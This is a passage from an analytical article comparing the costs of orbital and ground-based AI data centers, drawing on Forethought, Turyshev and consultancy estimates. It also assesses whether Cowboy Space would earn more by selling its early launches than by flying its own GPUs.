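The most detailed public comparison is Forethought's, from May 2026. It estimates the five-year cost of one gigawatt of AI computing in six scenarios, three on the ground and three in orbit. The chips cost the same in all six. In the orbital scenarios, satellites last five years and costs include the 38 percent surcharge for failed chips.

| Scenario | Five-year cost per megawatt | Without chips |
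|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 million | $12.0 million |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Ground, solar with batteries only | $42.5 million | $16.9 million |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 million | $22.6 million |
| Orbit, launch at $100, servers 17 percent lighter | $35.0 million | $9.4 million |
| Orbit, launch at $50, servers 54 percent lighter | $30.3 million | $4.7 million |

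The launch prices come from estimates of how often SpaceX could reuse Starship. In the analysis, a vehicle costs $90 million to build, and each flight adds $5 million for operations and repairs. If both stages fly ten times, a flight costs $14 million and carries 150 tons, or $93 per kilogram. Twenty-five flights would lower the price to $51 per kilogram. If SpaceX reused only the booster, the price would be $228 per kilogram.

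Forethought concludes that orbital data centers could match the cost of those on the ground if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram. It expects them to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track, but to provide little of the world's AI computing before 2030. Its scenarios vary too widely to help much in choosing a date. About 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031 in the slow scenario, while up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030 in the fast one.

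Holding the chips constant is sensible and makes the important differences easy to see. But the emphasis on launch prices obscures the model's assumption that the hardware will also become lighter or cheaper. Between the $250 and $100 scenarios, the cost falls by $13.2 million per megawatt. For a 40-ton satellite, cheaper launch would save only $6 million, or about $8 million with the surcharge for failed chips. The remaining savings of about $5 million have to come from lighter or cheaper hardware that nobody has yet mass-produced. The model also leaves out radiation damage to the chips.

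These results offer limited support for Cowboy Space's plan because they depend on Starship. At Falcon 9's costs, launching Big Iron would come to about $330 per kilogram of payload, even excluding the upper stage, which is higher than in Forethought's most expensive orbital scenario. To reach $100 per kilogram, Cowboy Space would have to run the first stage, the pad and the landing for $1.5 million a flight.

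### Why other estimates disagree

All estimates of today's costs find computing in orbit much more expensive than on the ground. According to Semafor's *The case for data centers in space*, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that it costs about four times as much, but that the difference could shrink to 30 percent within five years. The original analysis, *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), projects cost parity in the late 2030s but suggests that some orbital data centers could be viable sooner.

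Consultants disagree on whether orbital data centers can compete with those on the ground on cost. Bain's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* estimates that the launch cost for a given amount of computing could fall by as much as 80 percent by 2035, bringing orbital data centers close to cost parity. BCG (2026) finds that they would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground data centers today and are unlikely ever to compete on cost, even if they become technically feasible at scale within ten years. Futurum Group expects orbital data centers to reach parity first with ground sites that aren't connected to the grid, which is consistent with Forethought's figures for sites that run on solar power and batteries alone.

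Turyshev has since published a more pessimistic cost analysis. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports his finding that orbital data centers would cost 19 to 29 percent more than those on the ground, even with launches at $100 per kilogram. They would break even only if electricity on the ground cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than three times the industrial price in Texas and above California's 21 cents. At 25 cents, the break-even budget calculated above would rise from $9.3 million to $17.2 million.

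Forethought and Turyshev probably disagree most about the cost of building the satellite. Their results differ even at the same launch price: if both started from Forethought's cost for a grid-connected site, the gap at $100 per kilogram would be about $10 million to $13 million per megawatt. That would be enough to launch at least 97 extra tons, far more than the whole satellite weighs in Turyshev's earlier study, so a difference in weight probably doesn't explain the gap.

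Forethought's $100 scenario allows about $6.8 million per megawatt for the satellite and its launch, excluding the surcharge for failed chips. If the satellite weighed 30 tons, the launch would take $3 million, leaving $3.8 million for construction, or less than $130 per kilogram. Large communications satellites commonly cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram. Mass production and silicon solar cells should make satellites enormously cheaper, but no one has shown that they can bring the cost down to $130 per kilogram. Cowboy Space could settle much of this argument by publishing what its first satellites cost to make.

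Cowboy Space plans to discard a whole satellite when its chips are out of date. Turyshev's *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) instead assumes new computers every four years on a structure that lasts 10 to 15 years. According to Tomaswick, replacing only the computers would cut the mass launched by 43 percent but the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because new chips are so expensive. Discarding whole satellites therefore adds less to the cost of computing than the extra launch mass suggests.

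### Customers who might pay more

At full use, the ground data center in the break-even calculation costs about $2.20 per GPU-hour. If a Stampede satellite cost 50 percent more, Cowboy Space would have to charge about $3.40. An AI company that rents millions of GPU-hours would have little reason to pay the extra $1.20, but the higher price would hardly matter to a military customer that needed to find a missile launch in satellite data within seconds.

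Turyshev considers processing data already in space one of the most credible early uses, because being in orbit is itself an advantage. Data Center Frontier also lists disaster response, scientific computing and "sovereign AI," meaning computing that a government wants under its own control. Sovereign AI is a less natural fit because a country would be relying on an American company's satellite under an American license, although it might still prefer that to having no computing at all.

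Security could attract some buyers. Forethought argues that an AI model would be much harder to steal from a satellite, because no one can walk in and no employees work beside the machines. Attackers could still break in through ground stations or tamper with the hardware before launch. A hostile government could also destroy a satellite more easily than a guarded building, so orbit suits owners who worry more about theft than about losing service.

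Futurum Group estimates that orbital computing makes economic sense for about $1 trillion of the $3 trillion it expects companies to spend on AI computing by 2030. The $1 trillion includes projects waiting for a grid connection, many of which could use gas or move to another region. The figure is much too high as a sales forecast, especially for satellites that will barely have begun to fly by then.

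### Big Iron Express

Outside customers who fly through Big Iron Express could use up to a megawatt of power for computing "or anything else," as Nexithon Technologies puts it. Their equipment would presumably stay attached to the upper stage and draw power from its solar wings. A powerful radar, a very large communications satellite or a station for beaming power to other spacecraft could use that much.

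Few payloads need close to a megawatt of power, and a customer would take years to design one that does. The first buyers may care more about getting a launch than about the power. "Launch capacity is at a premium right now, if available at all," Yaffe told Woodburn.

Cowboy Space could earn more from its early flights by selling them to outside customers than by using them for Stampede. At Falcon 9's public price per kilogram, a 15-ton payload would bring in about $51 million, and the company wouldn't have to buy any chips. If it flew its own GPUs instead and rented them for $5 an hour at first, it would earn about $32 million over five years, with the failures and falling prices assumed earlier. After paying for the chips, it would have $6 million left toward the rocket and satellite.

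Cowboy Space hasn't published a launch price, and it would probably have to offer a large discount because the rocket has no flight record. But even at half of Falcon 9's rate, launching one outside payload would bring in four times what the computing would earn after chip costs. Selling the first several flights would delay Stampede, but it would give the company money and practice before it risked $25.6 million of its own chips on each launch.
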